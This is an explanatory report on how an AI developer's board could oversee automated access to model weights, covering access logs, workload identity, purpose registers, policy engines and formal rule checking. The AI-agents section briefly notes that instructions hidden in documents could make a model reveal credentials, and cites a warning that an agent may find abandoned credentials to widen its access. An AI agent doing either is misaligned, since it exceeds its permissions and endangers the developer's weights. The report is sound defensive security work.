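# How a board could review millions of automated accesses to AI model weights

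## Why nobody can read the access logs for model weights

Access review means checking who or what has used a sensitive resource and whether they had a legitimate reason. At a company that develops AI models, the most sensitive resource is often the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. People at the company read the weights occasionally, but programs read them constantly to train the model, test it and serve it to customers, and each read can leave a line in a log. The log soon becomes too long for a person to read, which is a problem for a board of directors that wants to know whether the company uses its weights only for purposes it has approved. No AI developer is known to have published an account of such a review for its board. Developers have documented parts of the problem, and other fields have methods for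 reviewing large volumes of records, but the rest of what this report describes is proposal.

RAND (2024) explained that weights deserve this attention because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: the data, the computing power and the improvements in method. A thief who takes them avoids those expenses and needs only some computing power and the model's architecture, a far smaller piece of information, to run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND also expected the size of frontier models, which reach terabytes, to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. That advantage is weaker inside an AI developer, where bulk copying is routine.

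### Jobs, identities and access events

A job is one run of a program, such as a training run or a process that answers customers' requests. It authenticates with a service identity, a credential that belongs to a program rather than a person. A developer can issue the credential only after checking what the program is and where it runs, a step called workload attestation. An access event is one logged read, copy or write of all or part of a weight file.

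One job can cause thousands of access events because a large model does not fit on a single chip. Engineers split it across many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, and each GPU saves and loads its own piece. The pieces of Llama 3, a model Meta released in 2024, ranged from 1 megabyte to 4 gigabytes.

### The life of a weight file

A weights file begins as a checkpoint, a snapshot that a training job saves so that it can resume after a fault. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that trains 10 to 20 complete copies of the model at once. One of those copies writes its state to storage every 100 steps. A step takes about 20 seconds, so the system saves a checkpoint roughly every half hour. If each GPU in that copy writes one file, a single training job produces roughly 200,000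 to 430,000 writes on a day without stoppages.

Restarts also generate reads of the weights. In the usual design, every GPU must be working at once, and one failure can send the whole job back to its last checkpoint. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, 47 of them planned. Automation handled nearly all the others, and people had to intervene significantly only three times, so there was seldom anyone present who could have vouched for the reads that followed.

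Meta did not publish a count of those reads, but a rough estimate is 7.6 million, or 141,000 a day, from restarts alone. This assumes that every interruption restarted the whole job on all 16,384 GPUs, and that each GPU read one file per restart. With one read per eight-GPU server instead, the total would be about 950,000. If the storage system logged each large file in several parts, the total would be well above 7.6 million.

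The 2026 figures are larger. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. On the same assumptions, one job would generate 8 million restart reads daily. Meta wanted to avoid full restarts because each recovery took up to 10 of the 18 minutes between failures. In its newer design, only the affected copy of the model restarts, and it fetches the current weights from the memory of healthy machines instead of from storage. This makes the storage log much shorter, but the weights still move between machines, thousands of pieces at a time, and the storage log doesn't record those transfers.

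Training jobs also restart for reasons other than hardware faults. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a job on 4,864 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, that went through 26 full startups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. Engineers there also stop jobs to return to an earlier checkpoint when training goes wrong, to drop an experiment that shows no quick gain, or to free machines for more urgent work. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 778,135 language-model training jobs in three months, about 8,600 a day.

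Evaluation and fine-tuning (further training for a particular behaviour or task) account for many more reads than recovery from faults. The best published evidence is another ByteDance team's paper, *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which counts how often jobs had to rearrange a checkpoint to fit a different number or layout of GPUs. Over six months this happened 1,870 times to resume pre-training, 13,080 times to move a model to another training stage and 19,844 times to evaluate one. The counts omit loads that needed no rearranging, so they understate the total, but they suggest that recovery from faults accounts for a small share of reads. ByteDance previously used a separate job to download the checkpoint, rearrange it and upload the result, which left another copy of the weights to guard.

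Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, has a faster cycle. One group of machines trains the model while another generates the attempts, and the second group constantly needs updated weights. By default, the training software in *Miles v0.1* (2026) sends them to every generating engine after each training step. A full transfer of a trillion-parameter model takes almost a minute. The developer Poolside sends them every two steps, according to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), and its transfers go directly from GPU to GPU, bypassing storage.

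Serving the finished model is the last stage, and the number of accesses depends on how the developer manages idle machines. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replayed a week of customer traffic from 1,100 GPUs at the Chinese company Ant Group and simulated a rule that takes a model off its GPUs after 60 seconds without a request. Each GPU then reloaded its weights about 99 times a day, or roughly 109,000 times a day across all 1,100. Cutting the wait to 30 seconds nearly doubled the number. These reloads come from the server's ordinary memory and take seconds. A developer that reloaded from disk would wait minutes and, if it logged storage reads, would add a log entry for every piece of the weights it read.

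A storage log is therefore both too long to read and incomplete. A developer that wants the full record must also log transfers between machines, which makes the record even longer.

### What a log entry contains

Cloud providers may not keep the log unless a customer asks for it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) classes reads and writes of stored files as "data events". According to AWS's *Logging data events*, it leaves these out of its logs by default, warns that their volume is often high and charges extra to log them. Google Cloud has a similar default, with exceptions only for some services of its BigQuery database, according to its *Enable Data Access audit logs*.

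Once logging is on, an entry is a short block of labelled fields. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* sets them out one by one. They include:

- the time of the request and the identity behind it;
- the action, for example a read, and the service that received the request;
- the network address and the software that the request came from;
- the parameters of the request, such as the file's name;
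- an error code if the request failed.

In a sample entry from AWS, a user account reads a file called product-info.json at 17:12:25 on 22 November 2024 with Amazon's command-line tool.

None of the standard fields in a log entry records the reason for the access. The closest substitute is an optional AWS extension that adds the labels a customer has attached to an identity or a file. A label could state the purpose if somebody attached the right one and kept it current. Without such a label, a reviewer has to infer the reason from the identity and the program, and neither is reliable. Poolside, for instance, uses one software library to run its models for evaluation, internal work, customers and reinforcement learning, so the library's name in an entry would not distinguish a customer's request from an experiment.

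The gap matters most when an intruder has taken over a service identity, which is the case a board would worry about most. The intruder can read a file that the identity is allowed to read, from a machine where the service normally runs, and the resulting log entry can match that of an ordinary restart in every field.

A log is tamper-evident if each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, and if someone outside the administrators' control holds the latest fingerprint. Any later change or deletion then produces a mismatch. The fingerprints show only that the entries have not changed since they were written. The log can still be too long to read, and it may not record why each access happened.

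### A worked illustration

No developer publishes its full access volume, so this example uses round numbers for an invented developer. It records 5 million access events and runs 40,000 jobs a day. Its programs share 400 service identities, and its managers have approved 60 purposes for accessing weights. The job count is high but plausible, since ByteDance's count of 8,600 a day included only training jobs.

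| Invented developer (illustration) | Per day | Per 90-day quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Access events | 5 million | 450 million |
| Jobs | 40,000 | 3.6 million |
| Hours to read every event, at 30 seconds each | about 41,700 | 3.75 million |

To keep pace, the hypothetical developer would need more than 5,200 people reading log entries eight hours a day, seven days a week. Even thirty seconds per entry is optimistic. A reader could take in an entry in that time, but would have to ask someone or search other records to find out why the access happened.

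A computer can easily process 5 million short entries, and every practical method of review relies on this. A program that has only the standard fields can count reads, sort them and pick out odd ones, but it cannot establish that a given read served an approved purpose, because those fields do not include the reason for the read.

Grouping events by job would save reviewers more time than reading faster. Each of the invented developer's jobs causes 125 access events on average, so a reviewer who could treat each job as one item would have 40,000 items a day. At 30 seconds each, that is about 333 hours of work, or 42 full-time readers, which is expensive but imaginable. However, reviewers can't rely on the service identity to group events by job, because the 40,000 daily jobs share 400 identities. Each identity covers an average of 100 jobs a day, and those jobs may serve different purposes.

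### What could reach the directors

A board of directors oversees a company's managers and is legally accountable for that oversight. Boards commonly meet about once a quarter for a few hours, and they also have to cover finance, strategy and appointments. If the invented developer's board spent a full hour on the log, it would get through 120 of the 450 million entries added since its last meeting. The board therefore has to review something other than the log, and there are four rival proposals for what that should be.

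One approach is for the developer to write its access rules as a program, which a computer applies to every request. Directors would see how many requests the rules refused and any accesses that someone allowed although no standing rule covered them. Another approach is anomaly detection, in which software flags activity that is unusual for an identity or its peers. Human reviewers investigate the flagged activity, and the board receives a short account of the strange cases and their explanations.

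An auditor can pick jobs at random and trace each one back to its code, approval and owner, and forward to its outputs. From this sample, the auditor can estimate what share of all jobs lacked a proper purpose, and give the board that estimate with its margin of error.

The last proposal is to reduce the number of accesses. RAND observed that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the full set. A developer could therefore confine usable weights to an isolated group of machines and show its directors a list, ideally short, of the ways in and out. Someone would still have to establish which job used the weights and which approved purpose that job served, and a standard log entry contains neither.

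## Linking each automated job to an approved purpose

All four proposals depend on knowing which job used the weights, and why. A written rule can't allow only evaluations unless the computer can identify which requests come from them. Software that looks for unusual activity needs a way to identify which jobs to compare. An auditor who picks a job at random needs records that link it to an approval, and even a small, isolated group of machines has to accept some jobs and reject others.

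To supply these facts, a developer has to prove which program is running, link it to known code, and attach a purpose to each run. Published standards and company documents describe the first two steps in detail. The best working example of the third comes from the protection of personal data.

### Proving which program is running

One widely deployed standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone. SPIFFE specifies a format for programs' names, a signed document that proves a name, and an interface through which a program obtains the document. The project also publishes SPIRE, software that puts the standard into practice. Applied to an evaluation job at an AI developer, the steps in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* would run as follows:

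1. An administrator registers the evaluation program with a central server. The registration entry gives the program's name and the properties that a running process must have to receive it, such as its user account or its location in the file system.
2. A small helper program starts on each machine. (SPIRE's term for it is "agent", which has nothing to do with AI agents.) The helper has to prove which machine it is on, for example with an identity document from the cloud provider or a private key in a security chip. The server checks the proof.
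3. The server gives the helper a credential of its own, along with only those registration entries that apply to its machine.
4. The evaluation job starts and asks the helper for a credential. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, collects that process's properties and compares them with the registration entries.
5. If they match, the helper hands over a credential signed by the server. The job presents it when it connects to the weight store, which checks the signature before it answers.

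Step 2 attests the machine, and step 4 attests the program. Nobody has to copy a password into a settings file, where a thief could find it.

The credential should also expire quickly. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the internet's standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), recommends short lifetimes and automatic renewal, with a check of the program and its surroundings at each renewal. The developer would then check a two-month training job many times. A thief who copied the job's credential could use it only until it expired, and the developer could cut off a suspect job by declining to renew its credential.

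The weight store receives the job's credential only if the job connects to it directly. Kasselman and colleagues point out that proxies and gateways often end one secure connection and open another, so the store may receive the gateway's identity instead of the job's. A developer that placed a gateway between its storage and its GPUs might not know which job made each read. To prevent this, the job can sign each request, so that the store can identify the job even when the request comes through a gateway.

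SPIRE confirms only the properties that the administrator chose to register. If an entry lists only a user account and a file path, anyone who can replace the file at that path can run different code under the same identity.

### Tying the identity to known code

Google closes this gap with Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the system that starts Google's programs and assigns them to machines. The main aim of Binary Authorization, according to Google (2019), is to stop a malicious insider from running an unauthorised job that could read users' data. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the process more fully.

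An engineer other than the author has to approve each change to the code. An isolated build system then turns the code into a runnable program and signs a certificate that lists the sources, the build settings and a cryptographic fingerprint of the program. When someone submits the program as a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy for the service identity the job will use. The same controller issues the credentials, so a job that fails the check never gets them. The check applies even when the person submitting the job has permission to start it.

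Google's default policy covers a job's settings as well as its code. This is essential for weights, because someone could steal them with a routine copying program by changing the destination on its command line.

Engineers can override the check in an emergency, but they must give a justification. The system then logs a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the identity. It also rechecks running jobs at least once a day, which catches jobs that started under an override or an outdated policy.

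An AI developer could not copy the arrangement unchanged. Google acknowledges that code review before deployment suits some work badly, such as the iterative development of machine-learning code, and it uses alternative controls there that it does not describe. This kind of experimental work is a large part of what an AI developer does with its weights. One of Google's more permissive policies could serve as a workable minimum. It requires only that the program be traceable to readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months even if the engineer never submitted it for review. Under a similar policy, researchers could run unreviewed code on weights, and a reviewer could later retrieve exactly what they ran.

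Google also lets several jobs run under one service identity. A log could therefore show that approved code read a file without showing which job ran the code. The developer still needs to give each job its own number and include it in the signed credential.

### The purpose register

A reviewer can know a job's identity and code without knowing why it ran. The same version of the same evaluation program could test a model before release, or give an employee free use of a model that the company has withdrawn. A purpose register lists the approved reasons for accessing weights, each with an owner, a scope and an expiry date. The version described here is a proposal. The table shows one entry that the invented developer from the previous section might write.

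| Field | Entry P-017 (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Test Model A for dangerous cyber capabilities before release |
| Model | Model A, final three checkpoints only |
| Operation | Read; no copying or writing of weight files |
| Code version | Evaluation program 4.2, identified by its fingerprint |
| Destination | GPU memory in evaluation cluster 3; scores go to the results database |
| Owner | Head of evaluations |
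| Approver | Head of weight security, who does not report to the owner |
| Expiry | 90 days after approval |

An engineer who wants to run the evaluation submits a job and cites P-017. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, confirms that the entry is still in force and that the code and cluster match it. It then gives the job a number and requests a credential containing that number and "P-017". Kasselman and colleagues' draft allows credentials to carry extra attributes such as information about the workload. The weight store checks the signature and copies the job number and "P-017" into the log with every read. A reviewer can then review the job's roughly 125 access events as one item with a stated reason.

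A computer can check the model, operation, code version, destination and expiry date against what the job does, but it can't check the purpose. If an engineer cites P-017 but runs the tests out of private curiosity, every field still matches. The register shows that a job stayed within limits that a named person approved for a stated reason. This doesn't prove the engineer's motive, but it lets a reviewer check the job against those limits and question the person who approved them.

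The register itself needs protection, because anyone who can edit it can approve a job that steals the weights. Google treats changes to its job policies as code changes, which a second engineer must review. The same rule would suit the register, which should also keep its old versions so that an auditor can see what P-017 allowed on the day a job ran.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described AccessManager, a service with similar approval and expiry features, mainly for people's access. It sent each employee's request to the approvers named in a policy. Access to storage containing weights needed approval from more than one person and expired after a set period unless renewed. GPT-4 suggested narrower roles to employees who might otherwise have asked for broad ones. Separate permission rules in Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, covered research jobs.

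That account is now more than two years old. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had reconfigured its research environment, removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, the permissions that remain in force between uses. It did not mention a successor to AccessManager or a register of purposes for jobs. OpenAI's recruitment notice for an *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes a team that builds access systems to protect model weights, among other things, and whose responsibilities include permissioning and orchestration. OpenAI presumably still has a tool of this kind, but how it treats automated jobs is not public.

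### Meta's purpose checks on personal data

Meta already checks purposes automatically, at a far larger scale than the invented developer would need. It built its system to enforce purpose limitation, the data-protection principle that a company may process personal data only for the purposes it has stated.

Meta (2024) explained why its earlier methods had failed. Engineers kept data for different purposes in separate datasets, each with a list of who could open it, and wrote individual checks into their programs. These checks needed constant auditing as the code changed, and they did not reliably control data after a program had read it and stored the result elsewhere. They failed when a single requirement applied across dozens of systems.

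The replacement, Policy Zones, gives data a label that follows it. Restrictions on a result must be at least as strict as those on its sources. Meta (2025) gave the example of a spam filter trained on information about messages, such as their delivery times. That information is labeled MESSAGING_DATA, and a central configuration lists the purposes for which programs may use it. The training workflow has a "model type", Meta's term for the business purpose of machine-learning work. Meta associates every access during the workflow with that model type and checks that everything the workflow writes, including the finished model, carries the right label.

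A checking service determines whether each query to Meta's data warehouse is an allowed use and signs information about the query. The signed information is sent with the query to the service that guards the data. That service used to receive only the information that identity X wanted to read table A, but now it also receives confirmation that the read has passed the check for MESSAGING_DATA. Meta's design shows that a system can send this kind of context with each access.

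Meta's warehouse runs millions of jobs a day. Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows daily, from hundreds of thousands of distinct queries. The invented developer's task would be much smaller, at 40,000 jobs a day. Meta also saves work by checking an AI training workflow's overall plan instead of every row of data it reads. A similar design for weights would need one full check per job, or 40,000 a day, and each of the 5 million access events would only have to carry the result of its job's check.

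These figures measure how much Meta checks, but not how often engineers chose the wrong label. They are good evidence that the volume is manageable, but weak evidence that the stated purposes are true.

The labour was much harder to manage than the volume. Meta needed years to connect Policy Zones to its various systems, and a complex requirement could involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. At first, the checks used too much computing power for Meta's busiest systems, but several redesigns made them ten times as efficient. Meta's first policy language could express intricate rules, but when the system blocked engineers, they could not work out why, so Meta replaced the language with plain labels. New requirements start in a logging mode that records violations without blocking anything, because immediate enforcement could stop products from working.

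An AI developer could adopt the logging mode to find out how many of its jobs match an entry in its register. If 2% of the hypothetical developer's jobs matched no entry, blocking them on the first day would stop 800 jobs, many of them probably legitimate. Logging them instead would give the developer a list of jobs to explain, and it could add entries or end the work before it started blocking jobs.

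Waye (2025), an engineer on the project, listed "label creep" among the difficulties in the talk *Policy Zones*. This happens when a program touches restricted data incidentally and everything it produces inherits the restriction. Meta has a separate process for removing labels, with its own safeguards and sometimes human review. Weights would raise the same question of which outputs should inherit restrictions. A fine-tuned or compressed copy of a model should carry the original's restrictions, but a table of evaluation scores should not. Somebody would have to decide about the cases in between, such as recordings of a model's internal activity that researchers keep for study.

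Weights are simpler than personal data in one respect, since a developer has far fewer models than Meta has datasets. But much of Meta's success depends on SQL, a standard language for database queries that a computer can analyse before it runs them. Where engineers wrote general-purpose code instead, Meta had trouble following the data, and in some cases it went back to keeping data in separate compartments. Training and evaluation code is mostly general-purpose. Meta checks AI workflows where they read and write data and models, which would work for weights in storage. This would miss transfers between GPUs that bypass storage, unless the developer added a check there too.

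### Shared credentials and vague purposes

The link between job and purpose fails if many jobs share one credential. At the invented developer, an investigator who had only the service identity would have to look into about 100 jobs. In a real case, OpenAI disclosed that many of its research workloads had, by design, shared one credential for a software-package service until July 2026.

Credential sharing often begins as a way around an administrative delay. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes how this happens with AI agents. It is an exploratory IETF draft by an engineer at Anthropic and does not represent the company's position. The person who creates an agent usually lacks the authority to issue credentials for the services it will use. In practice, all the agents end up sharing one credential, and the service can no longer distinguish one agent's actions from another's.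 Carleton proposes that an administrator approve the platform once, after which the platform vouches for each new agent with a signed statement. A scheduler could vouch for each job in the same way. Engineers would have little reason to share a credential if each job received its own automatically.

A unique credential is of little use if the purpose attached to it would cover almost any job. "Research on Model A", for example, would cover nearly everything done by people working on that model. An approver can test an entry by naming a plausible job that it would exclude. P-017 would exclude a job that read Model B, wrote a copy or ran outside cluster 3.

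The invented developer has 60 purposes for 40,000 jobs a day, an average of 667 jobs per purpose. Approving every job separately would require 3.6 million decisions a quarter, too many to make with care. Replacing the 60 purposes with 600 narrower ones would reduce the average to about 67 jobs a day per purpose. If each approval lasted 90 days, approvers would have 600 renewals a quarter. At half an hour each, these would take 300 hours, less than one full-time post.

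Narrower entries also make it easier to choose the wrong one. Meta makes the choice easier by inferring labels from the data a workflow reads, though engineers can override them. A developer could likewise fill in the usual entry for each kind of job and record every manual change. Engineers in a hurry will tend to pick whichever entry lets their job run, so a sudden shift of jobs towards one broad entry would be a reason to ask that entry's owner about it.

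### Jobs that start other jobs

Automated jobs often start further jobs. If a checkpoint doesn't fit the GPUs available for an evaluation, the evaluation job might start a conversion job to rearrange it. ByteDance's engineers once ran such conversion jobs routinely. If the conversion job uses only its own service identity, the log will accurately record that a conversion service copied the model, but not who wanted the copy.

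The conversion job should therefore carry the number of the job that started it and the same purpose entry, with equal or narrower limits. P-017 forbids copying, so the scheduler would block the conversion until someone approved an entry that allowed copying. This would be inconvenient, but it would prevent an approved evaluation from producing unapproved copies.

SPIRE does not by itself record which job launched a program. Its registration entries have a "parent", but for an ordinary program this is typically SPIRE's helper on the same machine, not the job that launched it. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, points to Transaction Tokens, a specification under development that would pass the context of an authorisation along a chain of programs and reduce the permissions at each handover.

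Tracing a job back through a long chain of automated steps may not reveal its purpose. If one nightly scheduling program starts thousands of jobs, for example, they all trace back to "the nightly run". The developer would need to attach a purpose to each task at the point where the work splits into separate tasks.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and uses tools until it finishes a task. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a job like any other, with its own credential. But Google's method relies on the link between a job's code and its behaviour, and agents weaken that link. A reviewer can tell roughly what a conventional program will do by reading its code. An agent with unchanged code can do something quite different if it receives a new instruction or the model chooses another method, so the code version in a register entry reveals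 little about what the agent will do.

Logs often don't identify the agent either. NIST describes a common arrangement in which an agent runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account. The agent can then do whatever the employee can, and the log records its actions under the employee's name. If an engineer's agent started 30 jobs overnight, a reviewer would see 30 jobs started by the engineer, who might not know about most of them. NIST also warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still find abandoned credentials and use them to get more access.

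Kasselman and colleagues would require each agent to have exactly one identifier. When an agent acts for a person, the log should record that person too. The language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because instructions that an attacker hides in a document could cause the model to reveal those credentials. A person could also approve each of the agent's requests, but NIST cautions that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking.

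The standards are unfinished. An IETF working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and continues it under another name. An earlier IETF draft from engineers at Huawei, *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2025), had already discussed giving agents independent identities. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project on the subject. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The agency was still seeking comments to help decide the project's scope, according to its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence").

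None of this work yet explains how to turn an agent's task into permissions. Kasselman and colleagues note that people usually give an agent its task in ordinary language and that someone or something must then work out which resources it needs, but they leave that step out of their draft. Carleton leaves out agents that act on behalf of a person, and the draft's section on attributing actions to agents is largely a placeholder.

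A developer could avoid part of the problem by having a person choose an agent's register entry before the agent starts. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why Model A's final checkpoint scores badly on cyber tests, and assigns it entry P-017. The agent could read that checkpoint in cluster 3 until the entry expired, and the weight store would block any attempt to read Model B. A reviewer still couldn't tell from the log alone whether a particular read helped answer the engineer's question, and would also need the agent's instructions and a record of what it did with the model.

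## Checking every access against written rules

A computer can check each of the invented developer's 5 million daily access events against written rules before it happens. If the computer refuses everything the rules do not permit, the directors need to review only the rules and any exceptions that people allowed. The check covers every access rather than a reviewer's sample, and it stops a forbidden read instead of revealing it weeks later.

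Companies that run very large systems already make most of the argument for automatic checks. Meta concluded from its work on personal data that it needed "programmatic controls instead of point checking human audits", partly because audits could not catch a forbidden transfer as it happened. Google's Zero Touch Prod project requires every change to the company's live systems to come from automation, pass a software check first or go through an audited emergency procedure. Google estimates that this could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated. The *Philosophy* document for Open Policy Agent, a popular rule-checking program, recommends automatic enforcement especially "when decisions need to be made faster than humanly possible".

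None of these sources covers boards or model weights. The closest precedent is how Google handles access to its most critical services. Employees need special access to those services so rarely that a security team reviews every grant by hand. An AI developer would have to make its exceptions similarly rare before its directors could rely on reviewing only the exceptions.

### How a policy engine works

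Engineers often write access rules into the program that holds the data. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) lists the drawbacks: the conditions are easy to get wrong, an auditor has to read the program to learn who can do what, and changing a rule means changing the software. The alternative, called policy as code, is to put the rules in separate files, in a language made for the purpose, and have a program called a policy engine apply them. Amazon's Cedar is one such language and engine. Open Policy Agent is another, with a language called Rego.

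With Open Policy Agent as the rules engine, the weight store would send it a structured description of each request. The engine would compare the request with the rules and with background data such as the purpose register, then return a decision for the store to enforce. Because the engine does not control the files itself, the rules would protect them only if the store enforced every decision and no other route to the files bypassed the engine.

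Cedar describes a request by who is asking, the action they want to take, what it would act on, and the circumstances. Each rule either permits or forbids the requests it matches. Cedar denies a request unless some rule permits it, and a single matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. A security team could therefore forbid all transfers of weights outside the company's own machines, and no "permit" rule that another team added later would override this.

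In plain words, a rule for entry P-017, the invented developer's approved cyber evaluation, might look like this:

```
permit the request if
    action        is  read
    model         is  Model A
    checkpoint    is  one of the final three
    purpose       is  P-017
    code          is  evaluation program 4.2
    destination   is  evaluation cluster 3
    today's date  is  before P-017 expires
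```

Two jobs then ask to read the same checkpoint.

| Field (illustration) | Job 18204 | Job 18377 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read | Read |
| Model and checkpoint | Model A, final checkpoint | Model A, final checkpoint |
| Purpose | P-017 | P-017 |
| Code | Evaluation program 4.2 | Evaluation program 4.2 |
| Destination | Evaluation cluster 3 | Research cluster 5 |
| Date | Day 40 of 90 | Day 40 of 90 |
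| Decision | Permit | Refuse |

The engine refuses job 18377 only because its destination is cluster 5, and no rule permits access from there. It refuses any access that no rule permits, so cluster 5 doesn't need a rule forbidding it. The decision is reliable only if the facts in the request are accurate. If users could enter a job's destination themselves, a thief would enter cluster 3, so the facts should come from the signed credential and the scheduler.

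Either Cedar or Rego would probably be fast enough to check every access. The invented developer's 5 million events a day average 58 a second, although a large restart could cause thousands at once. Cutler and colleagues found Cedar 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego on three example applications.

Errors in the rules are a bigger worry. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine ignores any rule that produces an error when making a decision. A broken "permit" rule blocks legitimate jobs, so engineers will soon complain, but a broken "forbid" rule lets through requests it should have stopped, and there may be no complaint. Cedar includes a validator that catches most of these errors in advance, so the developer should refuse to install any rule that fails it.

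Each decision can be recorded. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, the record contains an identifier, the request, the result, the time and the revision of the rules then in force. It can also list the rules that the request satisfied. An auditor could therefore see which version of which rule allowed a job's request, and the purpose stated in that request.

The decision log can be incomplete, however. Administrators can configure Open Policy Agent to mask fields, leave out whole classes of decisions, or record only a set number of decisions per second. Thousands of GPUs reloading a model after a fault would probably exceed that limit, and a thief's read at the same time might go unrecorded. The developer could detect missing decisions by comparing the number logged each day with the number of reads in the storage log.

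### Refusing an access or only recording it

A rule can flag a violation without blocking the request. Gatekeeper's *Handling Constraint Violations* describes three settings for the tool, which checks requests to Kubernetes. "Deny", the default, refuses a request that breaks the rule. "Warn" allows it but immediately tells the requester what was wrong. "Dryrun", like Meta's logging mode, allows it and only records the violation. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends switching from "deny" to one of the other settings while testing new rules or during work such as a platform upgrade.

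If 5,000 events a day match no rule, the engine may have refused those accesses, or it may have only recorded them and let them go ahead without anyone's approval. A report to directors should therefore count refused accesses separately from those that were only recorded, and state how many rules are only recording and how long each has been doing so. Otherwise an engineer could switch a rule to "dryrun" for a weekend upgrade and forget to switch it back, and the match rate would look the same as before.

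When a new restriction would break existing data flows, Meta's tools suspend enforcement for those flows, and engineers work through the list of suspensions until none remain. If an AI developer kept such a list and it stopped getting shorter, a director could reasonably ask why.

### Proving things about the rules

Developers usually test access rules by trying sample requests, which covers only the cases somebody thought of. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes a tool called Zelkova that can cover every case. It translates the rules into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that would make a formula true. The solver doesn't have to try every request to establish that no such values exist.

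Suppose the invented developer wants to be sure that no serving job can write outside its own region. It would have the solver look for a counterexample, which would be any permitted request by a serving job to write in another region. One rule permits serving jobs to write in their own region, and another permits members of a group called "migration" to write anywhere. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but the solver would find that a serving job in the migration group could write in any region. The developer could then forbid serving jobs to write outside their region, whatever groups they belong to, and run the search again. If the solver found no counterexample, the rules would deny every possible request by a serving job to write outside its region.

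Cedar's designers left out features that would have made such questions unanswerable. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, translating and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average, so a developer could run the analysis on every proposed change.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows how the tool compares an old set of rules with a new one and classifies the new set as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or a mixture. In the example, an engineer at a photo-sharing service splits one complicated rule into three simpler ones that appear to do the same thing. The comparison shows that the new set is less permissive, because a rule that blocks access to private files now applies to their owners too. For model weights, the dangerous mistake would be accidentally allowing more access, and the same comparison would catch it.

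A proof covers only the rules and the question put to the solver. It can't show that the region named in a request is correct, or that the weight store calls the engine. The developer may also have chosen the wrong question. For example, a serving job that can't write outside its region might still leak weights through its replies to customers.

The engine could also be faulty. Cutler and colleagues proved Cedar's main properties for a model of the engine written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The engine that customers run is a separate program, so the researchers compared the two on large numbers of random inputs. This testing found nearly two dozen bugs over the life of the project.

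*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk by engineers who built a simplified version of Zelkova, argued that its formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access rules. They could be right about the invented developer's 60 purposes, since two careful readers might well notice the migration group. The case for proof is stronger when rules change often, because those readers would have to recheck all the rules together after each edit.

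### Inferring reasons in hospital records

Hospitals have trouble writing precise access rules. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, point out that trainee doctors can change departments every week and that wrongly refusing access could harm a patient. Hospitals therefore tend to give staff broad access and keep a log, hoping to find misuse later. Fabbri and LeFevre tried to infer the reason for each access from the hospital's other records.

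They wrote templates, each a database query that must form a chain from the patient to the person who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment links them and explains why he opened her record. An appointment with a different doctor would explain it only if another record showed that Dr Dave worked with that doctor.

The data covered one week at the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff to the records of 124,000 patients. Simple templates explained 90% of the accesses, but mostly because the same person had opened the same record before. When someone opened a patient's record for the first time, templates based on appointments, visits and documents explained the access only about 11% of the time. Appointment records, for instance, named the doctor but not the nurses who worked with that doctor.

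To fill the gap, Fabbri and LeFevre used the first six days of the log to find groups of staff who tended to open the same patients' records, and treated each group as a team. With these teams added, the templates explained more than 94% of all accesses on the seventh day.

That figure overstates how well the method would catch misuse, because it counts a previous access as an explanation. A person who snooped once would then have an explanation for doing it again. An AI developer should not accept "this identity has read this model before" as a reason for access.

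With larger teams, the templates also explain accesses they shouldn't. Fabbri and LeFevre measured this by adding an equal number of fake accesses, which paired staff and patients at random. At one team size, about 93% of the first accesses that the templates explained were real. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology records, which should have improved the explanations, lowered the share to 66%. These random accesses are also easier to reject than those of a real snoop, who may work on the patient's own ward.

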